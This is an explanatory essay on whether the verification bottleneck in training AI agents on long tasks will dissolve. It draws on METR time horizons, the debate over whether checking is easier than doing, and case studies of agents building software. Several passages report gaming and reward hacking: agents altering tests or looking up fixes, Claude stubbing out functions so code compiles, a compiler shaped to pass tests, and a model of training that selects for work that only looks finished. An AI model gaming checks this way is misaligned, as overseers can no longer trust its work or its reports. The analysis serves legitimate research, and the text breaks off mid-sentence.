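# Arguments that the verification bottleneck on long agent tasks will dissolve

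## What is the verification bottleneck on long agent tasks?

The verification bottleneck is a proposed limit on how fast AI agents will learn to do long tasks. An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Developers improve agents largely by letting them attempt tasks, scoring the attempts and adjusting the model towards whatever scored well. This goes fastest where a program can score an attempt in seconds, as it can for much of programming and mathematics. No such program exists for a market study or a research project that takes several weeks, so someone has to read and judge the result, and often has to wait to see how things turn out. People who believe in the bottleneck expect the rapid growth in the length of agents' tasks to slow at about the point where programs can no longer score the work. Optimists expect the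 bottleneck to dissolve, for various reasons.

### How a score becomes better behaviour

The training method at issue is reinforcement learning (RL). Helen Toner (2025), in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, describes the version used to train "reasoning models", which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to predict the next word of a text, and give it a very large number of problems. After each answer, the training procedure adjusts the model to make similar chains of thought more likely if the answer was right and less likely if it was wrong.

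In the simplest form of the mathematics, each attempt pushes the model's parameters by an amount proportional to

(R − b) × ∇ log p(attempt)

where R is the attempt's score, b is the average score on that task, and the last term is the direction that makes the attempt more probable. Suppose an agent tries one programming task 64 times and 16 attempts pass. The average is 0.25, so each pass gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 64 fail, or all 64 pass, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Training feeds on differences between attempts, so whatever does the scoring has to be able to tell a better attempt from a worse one.

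A verifier, or grader, scores the work of a model called the generator, and the score is the reward signal. The verifier can be a person, another model, a list of criteria (a rubric) or a program. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives an example that uses a program. The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, collects fixes that programmers have already made to public software. It restores each project to its state before the fix and keeps the tests that came with the fix. Those tests must fail on the broken version and pass on the fixed one. An agent then receives the broken version with a description of the fault, and earns the reward if its repair passes those tests.

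Once such a verifier exists, scoring takes almost no resources, and computing power becomes the main limit on how long training can run. Toner gives this as the main reason developers concentrated on mathematics and code. She also distinguishes being easy to check from having a definite answer. Whether a certain reaction will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory. A request for a poem that satisfies fixed constraints has no single right answer, but a reader can quickly check whether the poem satisfies them.

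### What a time horizon measures

The time horizon, devised by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is the usual measure of how long a task agents can manage. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. Task length means the time a human expert needs, and the agent's own running time is usually several times shorter.

METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The agent then gets six runs at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. If h is the horizon and t the human time, the curve has the form

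P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half whatever the value of β. This is an average over tasks that differ widely. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

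The long tasks METR has in mind are like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Multiplying a task's length by the same factor also does not raise its difficulty by the same amount at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps.

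METR measures time horizons mainly on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which it designed so that a program could score them. A rising horizon therefore shows that agents are getting better at long work that can be checked this way, but not how they fare on other long work. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when it judges their output as a whole instead of scoring it by algorithm. Since May 2026 it has also warned that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. The November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, partly fills this gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found models still weaker at work requiring judgment than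 at coding.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for a bottleneck has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Recent gains in agents' long work come largely from training on scored attempts.
2. Open-ended work of several weeks yields few scores, and these come late, cost much and are noisy.
3. Nothing else supplies an equally good signal.
4. Therefore growth in the length of agents' tasks slows once the tasks run beyond a few days.

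Scored practice plausibly drove the recent gains, but outsiders cannot measure how much it contributed because AI companies publish little about their training. Consistent with this explanation, Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, credits RL with gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says in his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), that performance rises with the logarithm of training time across a wide variety of RL tasks, much as it did when developers scaled up the earlier stage of learning from text. Patel doubts that anyone outside the companies can rely on this. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he notes that no well-fitted public trend exists for RL, and cites Toby Ord's estimate that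 a gain the size of one GPT generation would need about a million times more RL computing.

Ord's figure suggests another possible reason for a slowdown. A 2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicts that horizons will grow more slowly once RL takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. That would happen even if every month-long task came with a perfect verifier, so slower growth in METR's time horizons would not be enough to confirm the verification bottleneck. Better evidence would be a widening gap between agents' performance on long tasks that a program can score and on equally long tasks that it cannot.

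Scores are scarce partly because longer tasks produce fewer of them for the same amount of work. A working month of about 160 hours produces 160 scores if it is split into one-hour tasks, but only one if it is a single project. The training procedure has to spread that one score over thousands of separate actions, with no indication of which of them made the difference. Delay comes mostly from the judging, since agents work faster than people. A faster agent does not shorten the time a buyer takes to judge a new product or a laboratory takes to test a proposed drug.

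A hypothetical example shows how much expert review can cost. Suppose a developer has 1,000 month-long tasks and lets an agent try each one 64 times, producing 64,000 outputs. If an expert at $150 an hour spends eight hours reviewing each output, the review costs $1,200 per output and $76.8 million for one pass through the tasks. It also takes 512,000 hours, or about 256 experts working for a year. A model that grades at $20 an output would grade them all for $1.28 million.

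Developers could afford the larger sum. Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge on the "billions of dollars" that already go to experts who write questions and example answers for training. The bigger problem is that training needs many passes, and each would have to wait for several hundred people whose expertise may be hard to find. Toner makes the same point about money and time, and adds that harder tasks need more specialised graders. So a developer would much prefer the $20 grader, provided its grades are good enough.

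Suppose the grader passes 90% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones. The average gap in score between good and bad work is then 0.5, compared with 1 for a perfect grader, so the training signal is on average half as strong. If the errors are random, roughly four times as many attempts will make up for it. Grading them would cost $5.12 million, still a fraction of the experts' bill, though the agent's computing would also quadruple. Systematic errors are much worse. If the grader tends to pass long, confident reports, more attempts will only teach the agent to write that way.

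Expert review is also difficult because a finished output often lacks what a reviewer would need. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate part or all of scientific research, most of them in computing. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method for checking that a finding was new, though Ding and colleagues warn that this novelty figure is rough because their coders agreed less often about novelty than about released files. An expert who spends eight hours on a research paper whose runs nobody can repeat can form an opinion of the paper but learns rather little about whether its claims are true.

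### Three demands on a verifier

The Qwen Team groups the qualities of a reward signal into three categories, which make it possible to identify exactly what is wrong with a grader. Scalability is whether the signal can be produced in the quantities training needs. Faithfulness is how fully the signal reflects what the user wanted. Robustness is whether the verifier's judgments stay accurate across varied and adversarial inputs, especially when a generator is training against them.

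The last demand exists because training changes the generator being graded. A generator rewarded by a flawed score will gradually learn to exploit the flaw. This is called reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For instance, a coding agent may look up the published fix or alter the tests. A grader that agreed well with experts on last month's outputs may therefore agree poorly with them after a month of training, even though the grader hasn't changed.

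According to the Qwen Team, most verifiers meet only two of the three demands. Software tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to fool, but they check only a small part of what the user wanted. Model graders are also easy to run at scale and can assess much more of the user's intent, but a generator learns to exploit them as it improves. Human experts judge faithfully and are hard to game, but nobody can hire enough of them. From its experiments with coding agents, the team concluded that a verifier has to keep changing as the generator improves.

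The classification slightly overrates experts on long tasks. As the Qwen Team points out, people who request work often cannot state all their expectations until they see a result that violates one. A month of work involves many more of these unstated expectations than fixing one bug, and an outside reviewer with eight hours will know only some of them. For open-ended deliverables, where many different results could be acceptable, faithfulness is in doubt for every kind of grader.

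### Whether anything else could serve

The optimists' main objection is to the remaining premise, that nothing can replace the missing scores. The most obvious replacement is text written by people, which language models learn from first. But Toner observes that learning to predict text tends to bring a model up to human level but no further, whereas RL on checkable problems can take it well past that level. People also seldom write down a month's work step by step.

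Users could also supply scores. Toner imagined in 2025 that once agents were useful enough for many people to use them, users might mark each finished job with a tick or a cross. The Qwen Team now trains on signals from user interactions and regards users as the most faithful verifiers. But those signals come from coding sessions, and a programmer gives hundreds of verdicts in the time that a user who commissions a month-long project gives one.

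Agents could also learn on the job as people do, from comments and experience, without a separate training run for each skill. Patel thinks this will come, but that human-level on-the-job learning may take another five to ten years. If he is right, the premise is true for now but will eventually stop being true.

### Who holds it, and in what form

The most sweeping version comes from Thane Ruthenis's March 2025 essay *A Bear Case*, which predicted that RL on language models "will not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". Ruthenis thought that having models grade one another or reason for longer might bring some gain, but only of a fixed size. Ruthenis made one exception, saying the rest of the forecast might not hold if RL ended up solving mathematics.

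The essay also makes a second argument, which is easy to confuse with this one. Ruthenis argued that agents lose track of a task once it grows more complicated than the patterns they have memorised, as when software agents break down in large codebases. That claim is about what models can do, regardless of who grades them, and it has held up poorly. METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours in August 2025, and nine months later it warned that its tasks were too short to give reliable measurements above 16 hours. These results don't refute the prediction about verification, because METR's original suite consists of tasks that a program can score.

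Patel emphasizes the variety of tasks more than their length. He argues that either models will soon learn on the job, in which case there is little point in training them on spreadsheets and web browsers beforehand, or they will not, in which case human-level AI is not close. He describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that image classification was easy to train for. Patel agrees, but answers that nobody will build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. On his view, verification can be a bottleneck even where each judgment would be easy to score.

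His dilemma leaves out a middle case, which Amodei raised with him two months later. Amodei said developers build training tasks to give the model enough variety to generalise, without trying to cover every skill, just as they once collected text without trying to cover every sentence. Early language models trained on a narrow range of writing generalised poorly to other kinds until developers trained them on a broad sample of the internet. He expects the same to happen with RL.

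Amodei still has a version of this worry. He gives 90% odds that within ten years AI will amount to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. His "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" about the long run concerns tasks that nobody can readily verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. If he is wrong, models will do all the verifiable tasks and many others, but never quite cover the rest. He is nearly sure that this will not happen, because he already sees skills carry over from work that can be checked to work that cannot. He offered no measurements in the interview, and he runs a company whose value depends on the answer. That gives him a reason to play down the doubt, but he raised it anyway.

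ronbodkin (2026) quantifies the argument in *AI Takeoff*, a LessWrong post that splits a researcher's judgment into two parts. The first is knowing which small experiments will still work at large scale, and later experiments test that soon enough. The second is knowing whether an improvement on the measured score is worth anything in real use, which is slow to find out and easy to game. In the baseline, AI improves by three standard deviations at the first and only half of one at the second for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, and AI that outdoes the top human experts arrives in February 2029. If both parts improve at the faster rate, it arrives in June 2027. Because the slower rate is an assumption, the model does not show that the bottleneck exists, but it does show that a severe lag in hard-to-check judgment might delay such AI by 20 months on these settings.

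### What it would mean for the bottleneck to dissolve

People who say that the bottleneck will dissolve may mean that accurate scores for long tasks will become cheap to produce. Comparing cheap grades with careful expert ones would test this claim. Others mean that the scores will stay imperfect but training will work anyway. For that claim, agreement with experts matters less than whether the model being trained still improves, by some independent measure, after long training against the flawed grader. Still others may mean that month-long tasks won't need scores because training on other tasks will be enough. Evidence for one of these claims can be irrelevant to another. For example, if a model learned to run month-long projects purely from short coding problems, the quality of the graders would not matter.

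Five replies recur in the debate, and all of them leave alone the premise that scored practice drove the recent gains.

The oldest argument that the bottleneck will dissolve is that checking is easier than doing, so a month's work needs far less than a month of review and scores need not be scarce and costly. The same intuition lies behind what the AI researcher Jason Wei calls the verifier's law, that the ease of training AI on a task depends on how easily one can check the result. A second argument is that scores will become less scarce because graders improve along with the models they grade, since a better generator can also serve as a better grader. This requires the grader to improve as fast as the generator gets better at fooling it. A third is that stronger models can grade the long work of weaker ones, which would reduce scarcity for every model except the strongest.

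The other two replies hold that something can replace outside scores. One is that models can produce the signal themselves, by criticising their own work or by competing against copies of themselves, as game-playing programs did when they surpassed the best human Go players. The other is that skill learned on checkable tasks transfers to the rest. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* defends a moderate form of this second view, arguing that developers need verification for the tasks they train on, and that the resulting models then often work well, if somewhat less well, on others. It also suggests that more work is verifiable than people suppose, because larger tasks can contain checkable parts.

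Toner's own guess combines several of these. She expects developers to find automatic checks for some further fields, which make up a small proportion of what people want from AI. She also expects what models learn in those fields to carry over enough that each remaining field will need only hundreds or thousands of hand-made examples. In the illustration above, one round of expert review for 1,000 tasks cost $76.8 million.

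## Is checking work easier than doing it?

Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that some tasks take far less effort to check than to do. Solving a sudoku means trying many candidates against the rules, but checking a finished grid is trivial. A team of engineers needs years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

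Wei also gives examples where checking work is as hard as doing it, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits most people would take years.

The website example is less clear-cut than it looks, because a visitor can see that the photos load but not whether the passwords are safe or the site could handle a hundred million users. The engineers spend a good part of their years of work on security and scale.

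### Verifier's law

Wei's verifier's law ties ease of training to ease of checking, which he breaks into five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the solution's real quality.
5. The check can rank many solutions to one problem, beyond passing or failing them.

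A month-long market study meets perhaps two of these. Model graders could read many studies at once, and readers could probably rank several studies of the same market, though they would disagree and need more than a few seconds. Taken alone, the law supports the people who expect a bottleneck. Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much better at verifiable tasks than at others. Optimists must also argue that long, open-ended work is easy to check or can be made so.

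As evidence for the law, Wei points out that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also notes that benchmarks that fail the first four conditions struggle to become popular. Few benchmarks therefore test hard-to-check tasks, so the results are little evidence of how AI would do on them. Mathematics is better evidence. In 2022 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow thought that AI that could fill in and verify the informal proofs in his papers was a long way off. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, he admits he failed to imagine that within five years models would be finding the proofs themselves.

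Preparation can make checking easier. Anyone with an answer key can mark a competition mathematics problem, and a reviewer with good test cases doesn't have to read code line by line. *Rethinking Verifiability* describes such aids as privileged information, which the verifier has and the generator lacks. Without the key, checking a bare answer is almost as hard as solving the problem, because the answer shows little of the reasoning behind it. Competition mathematics is therefore easy to check because people have written answer keys for it.

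An answer key can be worth a lot of work because it can be reused for every attempt. Suppose an expert spends 400 hours preparing the key to a 400-hour task, and each check then takes an hour. Over 64 attempts, the expert's work averages 7.25 hours per attempt, less than 2% of the time the task takes. But this works only if one key fits every good answer. Sixty-four market studies might recommend different products for different sound reasons, and most of them would lose marks against a key built from the expert's own study.

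### What computer science proves

Computer scientists have an exact version of the claim that checking work is easier than doing it. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group almost instantly by looking up 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the possible groups, and there are far too many to try.

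NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can also solve quickly. Whether P equals NP remains open, though 88% of respondents in a 2019 poll believed that it does not, according to Croucher (2026), in *Pope Francis Saw the ‘Gates of Hell’*. If they are right, some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the exponential time hypothesis, which had set a high minimum on the time needed to solve certain logic problems in NP. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm gives nothing new for many other NP problems. It makes no practical difference even to the logic problems, because on any input that fits in a computer's memory it still tries every possibility, as Szeider (2026) calculated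 in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people draw the wrong lesson from this. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the claim that checking is easier than solving within NP applies only to problems selected for easy checking. He calls this "rather a less impressive claim". His counterexample, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, is a computer program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops instead of running forever. Writing one is trivial, since it can just print a word and stop. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

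Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* gives a version of the proof, which works by contradiction. The simplest form starts by supposing that some procedure could decide whether any given program halts. Someone could then write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, looping forever if the prediction is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The procedure would be wrong about that program, so no such procedure exists.

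Writing a program that halts is easier than checking whether an arbitrary program halts, because the writer can pick an easy one while the checker has to deal with any program it is given. *Rethinking Verifiability* makes a related point about models, that a reliable verifier can be turned into a generator by searching for outputs it passes. The reverse does not work, because a generator may know only some of the correct answers.

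### Sending unclear work back

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Wentworth in the comments that a checker only needs to recognise clearly good outputs, not judge every possible one. He compared the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A buyer would need very precise instruments to judge a pile 6.0000001 inches tall, but can ask for a taller one instead, since the producer can easily make a 12-inch pile. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts and receives one whose behaviour they can't work out can ask for another.

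The producer can also make checking easier by supplying evidence. Another commenter in the thread complained that Wentworth's imaginary programmer hands over a program with no proof that it halts. Confirming by hand that 10,403 is the product of two primes is tedious, but it is much easier if the producer supplies the primes, 101 and 103. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to 17 million lines of code. It passed machine verification when, according to Croucher, mathematicians were still working to understand it. Machine verification was possible because mathematics, unlike market research, has a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof.

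Under Christiano's rule, a buyer misses some good work, since some of the mysterious programs do halt, but loses only time. Wentworth answered that the rule looks much weaker against a producer searching for outputs that fool the checker. Such a producer has no reason to send borderline work and will instead send work that looks clearly good.

Reinforcement learning can create this kind of pressure even when the agent has no ill intent. Suppose an agent does a task properly in 95% of its attempts, and the reviewer passes 60% of these and sends the rest back as unclear. In the other 5%, the agent produces something that only looks finished, and the reviewer passes 80% of those. If each round of training scales the frequency of each behaviour in proportion to its pass rate, the odds in favour of proper work shrink by a quarter every round, from 19 to 1 at the start to about even after ten rounds.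 After 20 rounds, the agent does the task properly only about 6% of the time.

In this example, sending back unclear work does harm because it lowers the score of proper attempts. If the reviewer had passed only half of the fakes, the same training would have eliminated them. So Christiano's rule holds under training if fakes pass less often than proper work. Whether they do depends a good deal on how much time the reviewer has. Fooling a reviewer who has ten minutes is surely easier than doing a month's work, but fooling one who has a week, expert help and the right to demand evidence may well be harder.

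Christiano and Wentworth also disagreed about how often a flaw is still hard to see after someone points it out. Christiano conceded that finding a security hole in a large program is hard, but said that confirming a correct report of one is usually quick. He had looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice counterexamples, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano thought this could be tested by looking for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm.

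His point matters for any scheme in which one model looks for faults in another's work. But another commenter pointed out that a reviewer who fixes every fault a model reports still doesn't know whether any are left, which is what a buyer of finished work wants to know.

### How often flaws stay hidden

In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argued that hidden flaws are common even in ordinary purchases. He wrote that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it in depth, it would usually turn out to be bad in ways he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. In the comments he gave the example of a desk and screen that hold the neck at an awkward angle, causing pain later that takes some work to trace back to them.

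Several readers objected that he had changed the claim. They argued that checking is still easier than making, since they can tell that a chair is comfortable or that a bottle holds water but could make neither. Both sides are partly right, because training needs checks that take little effort relative to the work, so that the reward signal scales, and that catch the flaws that matter, so that the signal is faithful. If a check takes 1% of the time needed to build a desk but misses the sore neck, an agent trained on it will have no reason to fix the angle.

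Wentworth also thinks that most real-world problems lie outside NP, and gives the example of choosing the best refrigerator by his own long-term values. A commenter objected that problems in computer science come with an exact statement of what counts as a solution. "The best refrigerator for me" has none, so it makes no sense to ask how fast a computer could check an answer. This seems right, and it means that arguments from P and NP have almost no bearing on open-ended deliverables, where the difficulty is in saying what to check.

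Checking is also hard when many people contribute to the work. Wentworth imagines 100 workers building an expensive product that fails if any one of them makes a mistake. If the product launches and fails, the worker who built one connector cannot tell, even in hindsight, whether that connector caused the failure, because isolating the fault would be a large project in itself. The same problem arises when an agent's month of work receives a single score.

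### Leike's case that evaluation is easier than generation

Jan Leike made the most developed argument on the optimistic side while he was working on alignment at OpenAI. He hoped that AI systems would do most alignment research and that people would only have to evaluate it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* he argues that evaluation is easier than generation across many fields. His examples include formal problems in NP, sports spectators who can tell who is winning but could never play at that level, shoppers who can compare smartphones they could not build, and companies that judge employees in much less time than the employees spend working.

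His last example, academic research, comes closest to long agent tasks. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours. Reviewing it takes 12 hours, for four reviews of three hours each. Yet when separate committees judged the same papers in an experiment, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% when it came to accepting papers rated good enough for a talk.

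The 77% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Reviewers may also share the same blind spots, so their agreement doesn't show that the papers' claims are true. Leike says only that the principle seems to hold for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and he acknowledges that whether such papers advance human knowledge is a separate question.

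Leike himself lists exceptions. Writing one's signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising the result as a dog. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot test them without laboratory equipment, and poor products are often widespread. This exception is the most relevant to training, because it shows what producers do when the checker is weak. Leike also doubts that reviewing code is easier than writing it when the reviewer may not run it. If the code might contain a deliberate trap, rewriting it from scratch could be quicker.

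In a comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Wentworth objected to an earlier version of the plan, arguing that training AI to produce research that looks promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. Leike accepts that a model can over-optimise any such measure, but thinks a measure can be useful for a while before that happens. Other critics pointed to tasks on which a model may be right but unable to show why. Leike's answer, similar to Christiano's, is to discard work that comes without evidence, even if it happens to be correct. He admits that the loss could be substantial and that people would have to do those tasks themselves unless a better technique is found.

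In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) proposed using AI assistants to help people evaluate work they could not judge alone. He called knowing when to trust the assistant a core open problem, and asked whether anyone has a good way to tell which economic policies are good. He claimed that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to generate, but on X he has described most of it as "not very crisp" and said that evaluating it requires research taste. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, thinks conceptual research is harder to evaluate than research that gets feedback from experiments or formal methods. An agent could spend a month on either type.

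### The checking ratio

Much of this dispute is about a quantity, and it helps to name it. The checking ratio f is the number of hours needed to check a piece of work divided by the number of hours needed to do it. Suppose that a grader can do tasks of up to H hours, and that checking is a task like any other. The grader can then check work of length L as long as f × L is no more than H, so the longest work it can check is

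L = H / f

The length of work a model can grade depends on f, the time needed to check work divided by the time needed to do it. A grader able to do 40-hour tasks could check 400-hour work if f is 0.1, because the check would take 40 hours. If f is 2, it could check only 20-hour work, so it could not grade the longest tasks it can do. When f is below 1, a model can grade work longer than any it could do itself, so it could help to train a successor on longer tasks.

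For a question with one right answer, f should not rise much above 1, because a checker can redo the work and compare answers. A commenter on Wentworth's first post proved a formal version of this. Redoing the work is a much weaker check when the deliverable is open-ended, since two good market studies can disagree. For such work f can be well above 1, as it is for the bison diet.

The formula flatters the grader, because H is normally a 50% time horizon. A grader that succeeds at half of its 40-hour tasks will also botch half of its 40-hour checks. On the curve that METR fits to its results, with the steepness β set to 1 for illustration, the same grader reaches 90% reliability only on tasks of about 4.4 hours. Its reach shrinks accordingly:

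| Checking ratio f | Longest work checked, 50% reliability | Longest work checked, 90% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 hours | 44 hours |
| 0.5 | 80 hours | 9 hours |
| 1 | 40 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 2 | 20 hours | 2.2 hours |

Training can tolerate some unreliability in the grader. If the grader guesses at random whenever its check goes wrong, it passes 75% of good work and 25% of bad work. The gap between those rates is 0.5, the same as for the $20 grader in the earlier example, so extra attempts would make up for the errors. But a faulty check rarely ends in a random guess. More often the grader misses a flaw and passes the work, and the agent learns which flaws the grader misses.

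The ratio also depends on how good the check has to be. Leike's NeurIPS figures give an f of about 0.012, and by the formula a 40-hour grader could check a project of more than 3,300 hours, over a year and a half of full-time work. That is implausible, because twelve hours are only enough to reach a verdict that another committee will usually share. Finding out whether the experiments support the claims would take much longer, and might mean running them again.

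There is also no reason for f to stay the same as work gets longer. It falls if one final test covers the whole job, as with a sudoku of any size, but it rises if the parts have to be consistent with each other. A report with ten sections has 45 pairs that might contradict each other, and one with 100 sections has 4,950. Suppose f is 0.1 for a 40-hour task, so that checking takes four hours, and checking time grows with the square of the task's length. The 40-hour grader can then check about 126 hours of work instead of 400. Checking time grows more slowly than this for most projects, because people divide them into parts that hardly interact, but only measurements on real deliverables can show how much more slowly.

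Finally, f counts hours of work but not time spent waiting. A trial of the bison diet might need only a few thousand hours of staff time, which a large team could supply in a week, but the results would still take years.

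## Which month-long deliverables can be checked cheaply?

No single checking ratio applies to all month-long work, because people check proofs, programs and business strategies in very different ways. Some checks take minutes but cover only part of what the buyer wants, and others take years. The table gives rough answers for six kinds of deliverable.

| Deliverable | Cheapest useful check | What the check can miss | When a fuller answer arrives |
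|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-in replacement for existing software | Run the old program's tests | Behaviour that no test covers | Weeks, once people use it |
| Faster program | Time both versions and compare their outputs | Inputs unlike the test inputs | Days or weeks, in use |
| Formal proof | Run a proof checker | Anything outside the stated theorem | At once, for that theorem |
| Maintainable codebase | Have a maintainer read the code | Problems that only later changes expose | Months, as people change the code |
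| Experimental research paper | Have experts read it and rerun a part | Mistakes in what they did not rerun | Months or years, through replication |
| Conceptual or strategic report | Have experts read it and argue | Mistakes that the experts share | Years, or never |

### Copies of existing software

The easiest large project to check is a program that has to behave like an existing one, since anyone unsure of the right behaviour can run the old program. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, used Anthropic's model Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once on the 535,496 lines, and that after 11 days the new version passed every test in Bun's suite. He put the cost at about $165,000 and estimated that three engineers who knew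 the code would have needed about a year.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, but outsiders can confirm that the new version is in use. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, searched his copy of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and found the names of 563 Rust source files.

Checking took little work because Bun's developers had already written the tests. On Linux the suite makes almost 1.4 million comparisons, and because it is written in a third language, TypeScript, it could run on the Rust version too. Weaker checks gave worse results. When Sumner asked only for code that compiled, Claude replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing.

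The 1.4 million comparisons did not catch every fault. The Bun team lists 19 that the translation introduced, all since fixed. One came from an instruction that runs in every Zig build but that Rust leaves out of release builds, so a feature broke only in the version that users received. After the tests passed, the team also set up a program that feeds Bun unusual inputs around the clock, which led to about 15 more fixes. By the team's count, the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one, so it is probably better than the original.

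Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set a harder task because he asked for a new program instead of a translation. His *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code, can build the core of the Linux operating system, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

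Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He found that the verifier had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem. At one point all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while building Linux. He then used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. A script compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler, so each failure pointed to a small group of files and the agents could work on different bugs.

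The compiler is still not a drop-in replacement for GCC. The code it generates runs more slowly than GCC's with every optimisation turned off, and late in the project new features often broke old ones. Lattner (2026), who had built a widely used compiler, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler*. He called it real progress, but found design choices that served to pass tests where a person would have written something more general, and concluded that the compiler would not work well far beyond its test suite. The 99% pass rate did not show this weakness, and finding it took an expert reading the code.

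### Greenblatt's estimate

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt describes setting agents to work on two software projects, each of which he thought would take people three to 30 years of labour. He estimated that the agents did three to 12 months of useful work. One program matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects, but had bugs and lacked features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free program of its kind.

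Code quality was low in both. Greenblatt had spent an hour or two writing guidance. He sometimes had to remind the agents of their priorities or tell them to keep going, because they tended to treat the work as finished before attempting the harder improvements.

From this and similar projects he estimated that, as of March 2026, agents had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. That is about 20 times the horizon on METR's suite. He had expected a ratio of about four, and now considers one well over 100 plausible. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, he thinks the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Together, these estimates imply that the horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on ordinary AI company tasks. People who believe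 in the bottleneck would predict such a gap, but the two kinds of task differ in more ways than how easy they are to check.

The horizons are much shorter at high reliability. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on these tasks would be years to decades, while the 90% horizon would be more like hours or days. A commenter on the post pointed out how odd that is. If an agent had the same small chance of going irreparably wrong in each hour of work, the two horizons would differ by a factor of

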